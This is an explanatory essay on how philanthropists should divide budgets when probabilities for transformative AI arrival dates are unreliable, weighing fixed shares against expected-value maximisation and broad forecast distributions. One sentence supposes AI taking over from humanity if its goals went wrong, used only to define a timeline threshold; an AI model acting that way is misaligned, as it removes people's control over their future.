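# Unreliable probabilities for AI arrival dates as a reason to divide a budget into fixed shares

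## AI arrival dates, expected value and budget shares

An AI timeline is a view of when transformative AI, or AI able to change the world on the scale of civilisation, will arrive. Timelines matter to philanthropists who try to reduce existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Some of the work they could fund is useful mainly if it produces results before transformative AI arrives, while other work is useful mainly if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive. Nobody knows how soon it will come, and people who agree about how uncertain the date is still disagree about how to divide the money.

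Forecasters use different thresholds for "transformative" AI, so their dates are not directly comparable. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a few examples of where the threshold might fall: AI could take over from humanity if its goals went wrong, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chooses a threshold this high because most plans should produce their benefits before that point, and plans that mature later will probably be seriously disrupted. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045, meaning he thought it equally likely to happen before or after then.

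A timeline can be a single year, but it is more informative as a probability distribution over arrival years, with some probability left for the distant future. To divide a budget, a funder mainly needs one number from that distribution, the probability that transformative AI arrives before slow work has had time to produce results.

### Why the date bears on pandemics and nuclear war

It may seem odd that a forecast about AI should affect how much to spend on preventing nuclear war. The link is that transformative AI probably changes every other risk when it arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligent AI, though likely a significant source of existential risk itself, could reduce most of the others, including those from future technologies such as synthetic biology. If that is right, the other dangers matter most in the years before it comes.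 (If AI goes badly enough, they stop mattering for a grimmer reason.)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war is one in a thousand each year. The total risk is then about 0.5% over five years and about 4% over forty. A programme that halved the yearly risk would do roughly eight times as much good if AI arrived in forty years as it would if AI arrived in five, and the difference would be larger still once the years needed to start the programme were counted.

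Uncertainty about the date does not by itself favour work that is slow to produce results. *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that, all else being equal, funders should prefer work on risks that might come early. One reason is that more people will probably work on the later risks, and extra work on any risk brings diminishing returns. But all else is often not equal. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists work on AI that is worth more if AI comes late, such as helping candidates for junior political offices who may later reach influential ones, or building a community of AI safety researchers in China. Detailed plans for cutting risk with existing techniques are worth most if AI comes soon.

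Work aimed at an early arrival keeps some of its value if AI arrives late, because it also builds a research community that can turn to other problems. Pandemic preparedness might likewise keep some value if AI arrives early, for example if AI-driven change takes decades to spread. But the value of both kinds of work still depends enough on when AI arrives that a funder cannot avoid the question of dates by choosing projects that are good regardless.

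### Credence and expected value

The standard way to choose under uncertainty starts from credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, given as numbers between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that AI will come early must, to be consistent, have a credence of 0.7 that it will not.

An option's expected value is the sum of p(s) × v(s) over all possible states of the world s, where p(s) is the credence, or probability, assigned to s and v(s) is the option's value in s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. With a 60% chance of rain, leaving it has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. At a 50% chance the two options tie, and below that the walker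 should leave it at home.

The choice also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting soaked is worth 2 and staying dry without it is worth 8. The ranking of the outcomes and the 60% chance of rain are the same as before, but leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4.

The walker's 60% may come from decades of weather records or from a glance out of the window, but the multiplication is the same. Expected utility theorists, who study this way of choosing, often treat probabilities simply as degrees of belief, so a probability based on little evidence enters the calculation in the same way as one based on a lot. The dispute stems from disagreement about whether this is acceptable for probabilities of AI arrival dates.

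### Known chances and unknown ones

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, which can be measured, and uncertainty, which cannot. An insurer can use records of thousands of fires to turn the danger of a building burning down into a predictable cost. A factory owner who plans to expand can judge how likely the plan is to fail, and even how good that judgment is, but has no group of sufficiently similar expansions from which to calculate a real probability. "Knightian uncertainty" has come to mean uncertainty for which no trustworthy probabilities are available. The arrival of transformative AI looks much more like the factory expansion than the fire, because it will happen at most once and there are no past cases to tabulate.

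People who invoke Knight's distinction tend to leave out his concession that someone facing a single isolated case will behave the same way whether or not anyone can measure the chances. In his account, the person will express their opinion as a probability and act on it. A bettor who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to act as though the chances were even.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds red and black balls in an unknown mix, anywhere from no red balls to 100. A bettor picks a colour and wins $100 by drawing it. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but with either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix.

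No single set of credences fits that pattern. Preferring the known urn for red suggests a credence below one half that the unknown urn will yield red, and preferring it for black suggests the same about black. But the ball must be red or black, so the two credences have to add up to 1. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, and later experiments gave mixed results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls preferences of this type a robust finding among many experimental subjects, but it also cites studies in which they are rarer than people usually suppose. A common preference isn't automatically rational, so it matters more that some of Ellsberg's respondents, including experts in decision theory, saw the inconsistency and decided on reflection to keep their choices.

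Ellsberg called what bothers people about the unknown urn "ambiguity". It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information behind a probability, and on how far the sources agree. Decision theorists now commonly use the term for roughly what Knight meant by uncertainty. Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high where evidence is scanty or conflicting, or where people's expectations differ widely, and AI timelines fit that description well.

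An imprecise credence can represent such a state of mind with a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. For the unknown urn, the range for drawing red could run from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person's imprecise beliefs to a committee whose members each hold one precise probability. Imprecise credences are appealing because someone whose credence in four degrees of global warming by 2080 is 0.75 would struggle to say why it isn't 0.7497.

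### Doubts about the model

The unknown urn is an easier case in one respect, because the bettor knows that it contains only red and black balls. Forecasts of AI usually rest on a model, such as the assumption that a trend in computing power will continue and that a certain amount of computing power is enough to produce AI. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether such a model has the right structure. In *Model Uncertainty*, Marinacci (2015) distinguishes it from the uncertainty that remains even when the model is correct.

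In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) distinguish three layers, which bets on a ball drawn from an urn can illustrate. If the bettor knows the mix of colors, the only uncertainty is the risk in the draw. If the mix could be any of several, the bettor is also unsure which model to use. And if someone may have added a green ball that none of those mixes includes, every model under consideration could be wrong. A forecaster can handle doubt about which model to use by averaging over several. Averaging helps less when the right model may be missing from the list, and with AI arrival dates that worry is the hardest to resolve.

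Deep uncertainty is the broadest of these terms. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the policy research organisation RAND, applies it to situations in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, so two funders with identical values could still face deep uncertainty about AI because they have no agreed model of how it will develop.

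### Buckets, fixed shares and integrated rules

A funder who distrusts the probabilities may not want them to determine the whole budget. Funders usually handle this by dividing the budget into buckets, each reserved for one view and spent by that view's standards. A bucket's share is fixed if the funder sets its percentage without comparing its opportunities with those in the other buckets. For example, a funder might give 60% to a bucket for early arrival and 40% to a bucket for late arrival. If an outstanding pandemic project turns up when the early-arrival bucket has only mediocre grants left to fund, no money moves to the late-arrival bucket to pay for the project.

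It could under an integrated decision rule, which is a rule for choosing the whole allocation at once from all the payoffs and all the probabilities the funder accepts. The simplest such rule is to maximise expected value with one credence, but others use a range of probabilities.

Large philanthropic funders divide their money into separate pools. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* sets out four broad worldviews that guide the organisation's grantmaking, and says that dividing its efforts is appealing because it is uncertain which worldview is most promising and has the capacity to support several. *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*, published under the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy, says it tends to judge grants in its catastrophic-risk portfolio by how much they lower the chance of a disaster endangering billions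 of people, and those in its health portfolio by gains in health or wellbeing. According to *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, funding bodies and research teams in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, organise themselves around cause areas and seldom directly compare specific opportunities across them.

These precedents only partly fit the case of AI timelines. The worldviews differ in their moral priorities and in the evidence they rely on, whereas two funders who disagree about AI dates may have the same goals. A funder can also keep buckets but compare and resize them every year. The argument about AI timelines concerns buckets whose shares stay fixed because the funder does not trust the comparison.

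### A budget of 100 units

In a simple example of the disagreement, a funder has 100 units of money and two uses for it. Early-arrival work, such as urgent AI safety research, does the most good if transformative AI comes soon. Long-horizon work, such as a slow programme to reduce pandemic or nuclear risk, does good only if AI comes late. "Early" means before the long-horizon work has had time to do any good, and p is the probability that AI comes early. The entries give the good that each unit of money does.

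| | AI comes early | AI comes late | Expected value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-arrival work | 4 | 1 | 1 + 3p |
| Long-horizon work | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3p |

The numbers are invented, and the zero is too pessimistic, but they keep the features that matter. Early-arrival work retains a little value if AI arrives late, and each use of the money is better than the other in one of the two scenarios.

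The last column follows from the definition of expected value. A unit of early-arrival work yields 4 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. A unit of long-horizon work yields 3 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 3 − 3p. The two are equal when 6p = 2, or p = 1/3.

Suppose the funder puts x of its 100 units into early-arrival work and the rest into long-horizon work. The expected value of the whole budget is x(1 + 3p) + (100 − x)(3 − 3p), which simplifies to 300 − 300p + x(6p − 2). The best choice of x depends on the sign of 6p − 2. If p is above 1/3, each unit moved to early-arrival work raises the total, so the best plan moves all of them, and if p is below 1/3, each one lowers it, so the best plan moves none. A mixed budget does as well as the best unmixed one only when p is exactly 1/3.

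| Probability of early arrival (p) | All 100 units on early-arrival work | All 100 units on long-horizon work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 145 | 255 |
| 0.33 | 199 | 201 |
| 0.34 | 202 | 198 |
| 0.60 | 280 | 120 |

Between the second row and the third, a change of one percentage point in p moves the entire budget from one use to the other. Near this tipping point, the wrong choice loses little expected value. At p = 0.34, a funder who stays with long-horizon work gives up 4 units out of 202. A large mistake about p loses far more. A funder who puts everything into early-arrival work when the right probability is 0.15 gets 145 units instead of 255.

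The flip depends on constant returns, meaning that the hundredth unit spent on a kind of work does as much good as the first. Real grants rarely have constant returns. If returns fall as spending rises, maximising expected value can produce a mixed budget even for someone who trusts p completely. The example assumes constant returns so that any split in the budget must come from doubt about p.

Suppose the funder can say only that p lies somewhere between 0.15 and 0.6. Values above one third favour putting all the money into early-arrival work, and values below it favour putting it all into the other use, so expected value alone cannot settle the choice. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 would not cause this problem, because every value in it favours early-arrival work. With the wider range, the funder needs either a reason to choose one number or a further rule for acting without one.

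There are three main proposals for setting a budget when the probabilities for AI arrival dates are unreliable. Defenders of fixed shares hold that no probability of early arrival is reliable enough to guide the budget, so each view of the dates should get a set percentage as insurance against error. Ord and others who favour one broad distribution would account for the doubt by spreading the probabilities over many years, then weigh all the options together. The third proposal is to keep a range of probabilities, because no single number is justified, and use a decision rule that still chooses the whole budget at once.

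## The case for fixed shares when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The case for fixed shares has five steps. As before, p is the probability that transformative AI comes before long-horizon work has had time to do any good.

1. The best allocation depends steeply on p.
2. The available values of p come from models whose structure is in doubt.
3. A funder who maximises on an error-prone estimate tends to choose whatever the errors flatter.
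4. A share fixed in advance limits the damage that any one error can do.
5. So each plausible view of the dates should have its own share of the budget.

People who write about AI timelines have argued directly for steps 1 and 2 of the argument. Step 3 comes from decision analysis and is not specific to AI. Step 4 comes mostly from philanthropists and philosophers asking how to divide resources between moral outlooks. Some of this borrowed reasoning depends on conditions that arrival dates may not meet, so the conclusion has less support than the individual steps might suggest.

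### How much hangs on p

Forethought's researchers split the decision about when to spend on AI into how probable each timeline is and how much a given strategy would achieve if that timeline were right. They call the second part leverage. In the 100-unit example, the payoffs in the table are the leverage, and with those payoffs the whole budget moves from one option to the other when p crosses one third.

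Estimates of leverage are guesses too, and errors in them move the tipping point. If a unit of long-horizon work did 4 units of good in a late-arrival world instead of 3, its expected value would be 4 − 4p, and the tipping point would rise to 3/7, or about 0.43. A funder with p at 0.4 would then move everything from early-arrival work to long-horizon work without learning anything new about when AI will arrive.

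The doubts about timeline models concern their structure as well as their inputs. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, rested on a forecast in which the length of the tasks AI can complete might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025) attacked that forecast and argued that most of the objections still applied after the forecasters updated it in June 2025. *The practical value of flawed models*, an admiring reply, also doubts the growth curve. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code. The reply still defends using flawed models in practice.

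The forecasters later rebuilt their model. The new version, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous one had. That milestone is narrower than transformative AI. Much of the shift came from a changed assumption about how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. For a pandemic programme that needs eight years to produce results, a revision of that size could move a good deal of probability across the eight-year mark. In his essay *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes AI's effect on AI research as one of his biggest blank spots. He writes that once AI systems are improving AI, progress could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and that nobody knows how fast it will go.

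### When the model may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how the chance that a model is wrong can swamp the probability it reports. (This is the same Toby Ord who now argues for broad timelines.) Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

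P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the chance of both is one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, so almost all of the danger comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

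A one-in-a-thousand allowance for error is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also describe errors by very capable people. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Before anyone knew about radioactive decay, Lord Kelvin calculated from heat conduction that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin's error is the more worrying precedent for AI dates, because the true age, about 4.5 billion years, is more than a hundred times the top of his range.

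However, the swamping effect depends on the reported probability being tiny. Ord and colleagues note that for a moderately high probability, the correction might only change 10% to 10.001%. They also note that doubt raises the estimate in their cases only because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. For a middling probability, doubt could move the estimate either way.

Probabilities for early AI are usually middling. Suppose a timeline model gives p = 0.6, and the funder would guess 0.15 if the model turned out to be worthless. A one in a thousand chance that the model is worthless lowers p to 0.5996, which does not change the budget. If a is the funder's credence that the model is sound, p becomes 0.6a + 0.15(1 − a), which falls below one third only when a is less than about 0.41. The funder has to think the model more likely wrong than right before the doubt changes the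 decision. Given the arguments over *AI 2027*, that is not an outlandish opinion, but it requires much more doubt than the safety example did.

The formula also returns a single probability. A funder who sets a = 0.3 gets p = 0.285 and, with constant returns, puts everything into long-horizon work. Nothing so far supports fixed shares. Defending them requires arguing that the corrected probability is untrustworthy too, and that argument has some merit. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values for the chance of a flaw, and for the risk if there is one, are very unlikely to be available. Crude guesses are enough to show that one in a billion is far too low, but not to show whether p is above or below one third. If the funder can say only that a is between 0.3 and 0.5, the corrected p is between 0.285 and 0.375, and the tipping point of one third is near the middle of that range.

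### The optimizer's curse

Errors in estimates do additional harm when someone uses the estimates to choose between options. Suppose a funder scores several options, and each score is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest-scoring option probably ranked first partly by luck, so on average it will turn out worse than its score suggested. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

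In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. In a correction to the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average at 0.54 when neighbouring true values differ by one standard deviation and 0.07 when they differ by three. The chance of picking the best option rises from 73% in the first case to 98% in the second. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. Luke Muehlhauser (2011) explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that it is about two standard deviations with thirty equally good options.

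The curse also appears in the 100-unit budget, where a single error affects both options. Suppose the right value of p is exactly one third, so that either use of the money is worth 200, and the funder's estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Early-arrival work appears to be worth 260 when the estimate is too high, and long-horizon work appears to be worth 260 when it is too low. The funder therefore always expects 260 and gets 200, even though the estimate of p is right on average.

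If the right probability is one third, both uses are equally good, so the only harm from an error is a false expectation. If it is 0.25, an error can also cause a bad choice. An estimate of 0.45 makes early-arrival work look worth 235 when it is worth 175, so the funder passes up long-horizon work worth 225. An estimate of 0.05 leads to the right choice, but the funder expects 285 from it and gets 225.

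Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment rather than fixed shares. The decision-maker combines each estimate with what seemed likely beforehand, then chooses the option with the best adjusted estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the blogger co-wrote a paper using the same approach, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a year after Smith and Winkler's paper. The method pulls noisy estimates towards a common average, and pulls the noisier ones more strongly.

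In the example, suppose the funder thought p was 0.25 before the estimate of 0.45 came in. Giving the new estimate a quarter of the weight moves p to 0.3, and the money correctly stays in long-horizon work. Giving it half the weight moves p to 0.35, and all the money is wrongly moved out of long-horizon work. The remedy is sound, but someone has to choose the starting point and the weight. For a choice among thirty similar grants, the record of past grants can help with both. There is no such record for the arrival of transformative AI, so the curse does lend some support to fixed shares in this case.

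### Putting a limit on fragile arguments

The best argument against adjusting the shares anyway, as well as one can, comes from *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a GiveWell essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator. In sequence thinking, one uses a single model of the world, breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, one looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs what each implies by how robust that perspective is. By robust, Karnofsky means roughly that the view would probably survive more information and thought.

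A cluster thinker "sandboxes" a fragile perspective, capping its influence however large a number it produces. So a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker cuts the space charity's estimated value by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, then by 80% and another 95% for expert opinion and track record. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, and the space charity still comes out ahead. The cluster thinker counts that result in the space charity's favour but chooses the vaccines, because the more reliable considerations mostly support them.

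The essay also imagines a drunk person considering a clever argument for jumping from a height. They could discount the argument because they are drunk, but they would be choosing the discount while drunk. A firm limit on how much a strange argument may count avoids this problem. Someone who doubts their own judgement about when AI will arrive can object to adjusted probabilities for the same reason, since they would be using that judgement to make the adjustment.

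The essay addresses a somewhat different problem from an unreliable p, though. Sandboxing is most useful against enormous multipliers, and the payoffs in the 100-unit example range only from 0 to 4. The concern that one badly estimated parameter can decide everything still applies. Cluster thinking also weighs the perspectives against each other to reach a single choice. Karnofsky's cluster thinker funds the vaccines and doesn't send 30% of the money to space research. A funder could think this way about AI dates without dividing the budget into buckets.

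### What a fixed share protects against

A fixed share limits the influence of any AI forecast, however persuasive, because the funder decides in advance the largest part of the budget that can depend on it. The table shows the total good done by four ways of dividing 100 units.

| Early-arrival / long-horizon units | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 60 / 40 | 240 | 180 |
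| 50 / 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 300 |

The even split does 200 units of good whenever AI arrives, so its expected value is 200 for every possible p. Errors in p have no effect on it only because of the invented payoffs, but dividing a budget also reduces their effect in other cases. The 60/40 budget has an expected value of 189 if the right p is 0.15 and 216 if it is 0.6, while the expected value of an all-in budget on early-arrival work ranges from 145 to 280. However, at either value of p, the better all-in plan has a higher expected value than both mixtures.

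The even split also guarantees the outcome, so it is easy to confuse insurance against bad luck with insurance against an unreliable probability. Suppose p is 0.6 and as reliable as the odds for an urn with a known mix of balls. Putting everything into early-arrival work has an expected value of 280, with a 40% chance of achieving only 100. A cautious funder might still prefer a certain 200 to insure against bad luck, much as investors diversify to avoid ruin. Karnofsky rejected that motive in the 2016 essay that set out worldview diversification for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. A philanthropist who fails to do any good does not go bankrupt, so the funder aimed to be neutral about risk.

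Insurance against a wrong model covers the loss a funder suffers by acting on a probability of 0.6 when the evidence, properly understood, supports 0.15. Good and bad luck tend to even out somewhat across many unrelated bets, but a mistaken model of AI progress distorts every grant that relies on it in the same direction.

A third motive for splitting is fairness between views. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky imagines people with different values making an agreement before any of them knows who will end up rich. They might all promise that whoever does will spend something on the others' most important causes. This is attractive when one person cares about animals and another doesn't, but in a factual disagreement about AI dates, neither side is wronged if a funder spends according to the better forecast. The five-step argument therefore has to justify splitting as insurance against a wrong model,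 without relying on risk aversion or fairness.

### Similar value and diminishing returns

Karnofsky's 2016 essay is the most developed defence of dividing a philanthropic budget between views, and it has two main supports. One is doubt about the way we model expected value, which goes beyond doubt about any single estimate. Some people think that work on the far future is the best bet even if the arguments for it are more than 99% likely to be wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky did not accept that multiplying the probability by the stakes settles the matter. Taking everything into account, including uncertainty about "our fundamental way of modeling expected value", he judged that the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value. He said that the uncertainty behind this judgement was difficult to model formally.

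The other argument for fixed shares is diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, once a funder already gave tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money might achieve only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a sum Y achieves 5X when spent on the best one and X when spent on any of the others. Spreading 10Y evenly achieves 5X + 9X = 14X. Spending it all on the best worldview only doubles the 5X to 10X.

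Karnofsky then supposed that the estimates contain errors, so that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money now achieves at least 1,008X, because some of it is certain to reach the 1,000X worldview. Putting it all into the worldview that looks best has a one in ten chance of picking the 1,000X one and achieves about 208X on average. Spreading therefore achieves nearly 5 times as much, up from 1.4 times without the errors.

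Spreading the money comes out ahead mostly because of diminishing returns, rather than because it insures against error. With constant returns, putting all 10Y behind the apparent best would achieve 10 × (0.1 × 1,000X + 0.8 × 5X), or about 1,040X on average, slightly more than spreading the money achieves. The one in ten chance of putting ten times the money behind the winner makes up for the nine in ten chance of missing it. Spreading would still make the result far steadier, but Karnofsky had said he was not seeking steadiness.

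So a large part of this case for diversification is an ordinary expected-value calculation. Karnofsky also said that the argument holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value, since a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Views about AI dates can meet this condition, as in the 100-unit example, where neither use of the money is more than about two and a half times as good as the other while p is between 0.15 and 0.6.

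The essay stops short of fixed shares, however. It says that worldview diversification does not mean anything as specific as an even division. At the time, the funder tended to put money into each cause until returns fell off sharply or until the money could clearly do more elsewhere, and that second condition requires the very comparison between causes that a fixed share rules out. (Karnofsky returned to how to divide the money in an update in 2018.)

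### Fallible funders and small donors

Someone can accept that maximising expected value is right in principle and still refuse to do it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell takes this position on moral uncertainty in *The train to crazy town* (2026). Weighing every theory by its credibility and its stakes, and then perhaps committing everything to the one that scores highest, may be a good approach for ideal agents. Chappell thinks it is too risky for the rest of us because we are bad at finding the flaw in a chain of superficially plausible reasoning. Chappell would instead divide resources among "subagents", each representing one credible worldview, roughly in proportion to how credible it is. If a worldview should not have been included, the mistake wastes only that worldview's small share.

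Chappell's proposal is the closest thing in the wider debate to step 4, and much of it applies to dates, since people can misjudge a forecast as easily as a moral theory. But Chappell also wants to stop theories with astronomical stakes from overriding all the others, which is less of a danger when the question is whether p is 0.3 or 0.4. Chappell concedes that the allocation is somewhat arbitrary and claims only that it is hard to beat with confidence, not that it is optimal. The shares can also change as the worldviews become more or less credible.

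*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, a forum post by Johan, gives different reasons for diversifying. After two years of working only on AI safety, Johan had come to doubt that its expected value was clearly positive. One reason is that long-run effects are so hard to foresee. Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, for example, may have increased the risk of extinction. The other reason is moral, since someone who cares only about reducing suffering might fear that a surviving humanity would take factory farming into space. Johan concludes that people should spread their resources across causes and moral frameworks, in proportion to how likely each framework is to be correct and how much seems to be at stake. Arrival dates come up mainly in the post's career advice rather than in this argument.

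j_we, a doctoral student in AI safety, agreed about the uncertainty but did not think the conclusion followed for individuals. In j_we's view, diversification makes sense for reducing downside risk or for avoiding diminishing returns. An individual who wants to maximise expected impact has no need of the first, and one person's contribution is too small to run into the second. A large funder might have reason to diversify, and so might a whole community. Karnofsky had already drawn much the same line, writing that worldview diversification did not make sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

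Johan replied that the expected value formula itself breaks down when nobody can say what the probability is. This is again the worry about a wrong model, and it applies to a donor of any size. But a small donor has an easier way to insure against it, because other people are already spending money on other views. Chappell also argues that giving everything to the most neglected cause may be an individual's best way to diversify society's overall portfolio. If most donors give on the assumption that AI will arrive early, someone with $1,000 and no confidence in any forecast could reasonably give all of it to pandemic preparedness.

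A commenter on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* objected that someone who is totally clueless about whether a cause does good has no reason to give it any share at all. Large funders cannot easily avoid this objection. Johan agreed that the post had switched between weak confidence and complete cluelessness. Fixed shares for AI dates face the same problem. A funder who knew nothing about p could not say which views were plausible, and would have no grounds for denying a bucket to the view that AI will arrive next week.

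Defenders of fixed shares have a stronger case if they claim less ignorance. They can say that a funder can tell plausible views from silly ones, and even rank them roughly, but cannot tell whether p, the probability of early arrival, is above or below one third. If each bucket's share equals the funder's credence in its view, a change of one percentage point in p moves one unit of money, whereas a maximiser would move all 100 units if that change crossed one third. A funder who vaguely puts the chance of early arrival at 30 to 40% can therefore set a share of about a third, but cannot work out whether to spend all 100 units on early-arrival work or none.

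## The case for one broad distribution of dates

A funder who vaguely puts the chance of early arrival at 30 to 40% has nearly given a probability, and people who favour one broad distribution think the funder should go on to give one. They accept that any single model of AI progress may be wrong, but they think the probabilities should account for this doubt. They would have the funder give each plausible model some weight, combine the models into one distribution of dates, and use it to compare all the ways to spend the money.

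### Averaging over models

Marinacci gives the example of John, a 70-year-old smoker deciding whether to buy insurance against heart disease. Five online calculators from hospitals and medical bodies put his chance of a heart attack in the next ten years at 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. If John trusts them equally, he can take the average, 36%. If he suspects that the two calculators showing 25% share a model and counts them as one, the average is about 39%.

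The same method works for AI dates. Each model i gives a probability pᵢ that AI will come early, and the weight wᵢ is the funder's credence that model i is the right one. The weights add up to 1, and

P(early) = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ.

Marinacci averages each option's expected value across the models instead of averaging their probabilities. He notes that when the models come from different experts, the weights can reflect how reliable each expert is.

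Here are three invented models applied to the 100-unit budget.

| Model | Weight | Probability of early arrival | All on early-arrival work | All on long-horizon work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | 0.3 | 0.60 | 280 | 120 |
| Present trends continue | 0.4 | 0.30 | 190 | 210 |
| Progress stalls | 0.3 | 0.15 | 145 | 255 |
| Weighted average | | 0.345 | 203.5 | 196.5 |

The average probability, 0.345, is slightly above the tipping point of one third, so all the money goes to early-arrival work. A funder who fully trusted a single model that gave 0.345 would do the same and expect the same 203.5 units. Expected value is linear in p, so averaging the totals gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities first. For a single choice with constant returns, only the average probability matters, however much the models differ.

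Many people who distrust the models will find this hard to accept. The funder in the table has serious doubts, but they affect the budget only by moving the average.

### What a funder could gain by waiting

The spread between the models does matter if the funder can learn something before spending. If it could find out which of the three models was right, it would choose early-arrival work under the first and long-horizon work under the other two, for an expected total of 0.3 × 280 + 0.4 × 210 + 0.3 × 255 = 244.5. That is 41 units more than it expects from choosing now. The funder could spend up to about 16 of its 100 units on research that settled the question and still expect to do better than by choosing now. A funder already certain that one model was right would see no point in the research.

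Real evidence about arrival dates is rarely decisive. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when AI will automate coding. The project answered that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If progress is slower than expected, the probability spreads over more distant years. A funder who waits a year might therefore become less sure of the date.

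Toby Ord is more pessimistic about waiting. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that the uncertainty will very probably last until transformative AI arrives, when it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. He also criticizes officials who hear that experts are unsure and then plan for whichever date they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

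### Ord's broad distribution

Ord's March 2026 essay is the fullest statement of this position on AI dates. He argues that lasting disagreement among experts should give everyone a broad distribution. Someone with a narrow distribution has to believe that the many equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to have the clearer view. These people also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

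Ord also argues that the experts' own distributions are already broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting AI soon. At the time of the essay, his single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out a 10% chance at each end, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker grasping this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion understates how informative the distribution is, but still summarizes it better than "four years" does.

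Ord also looks at forecasts from 2023 in which Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord says one could do a lot worse than to mix the three. That is the averaging formula, with forecasters in place of models. (Since then, Kokotajlo's dates have moved later and Erdil's earlier.)

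Ord's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and that doubles the rate of progress, was 2038. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away, and he put the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

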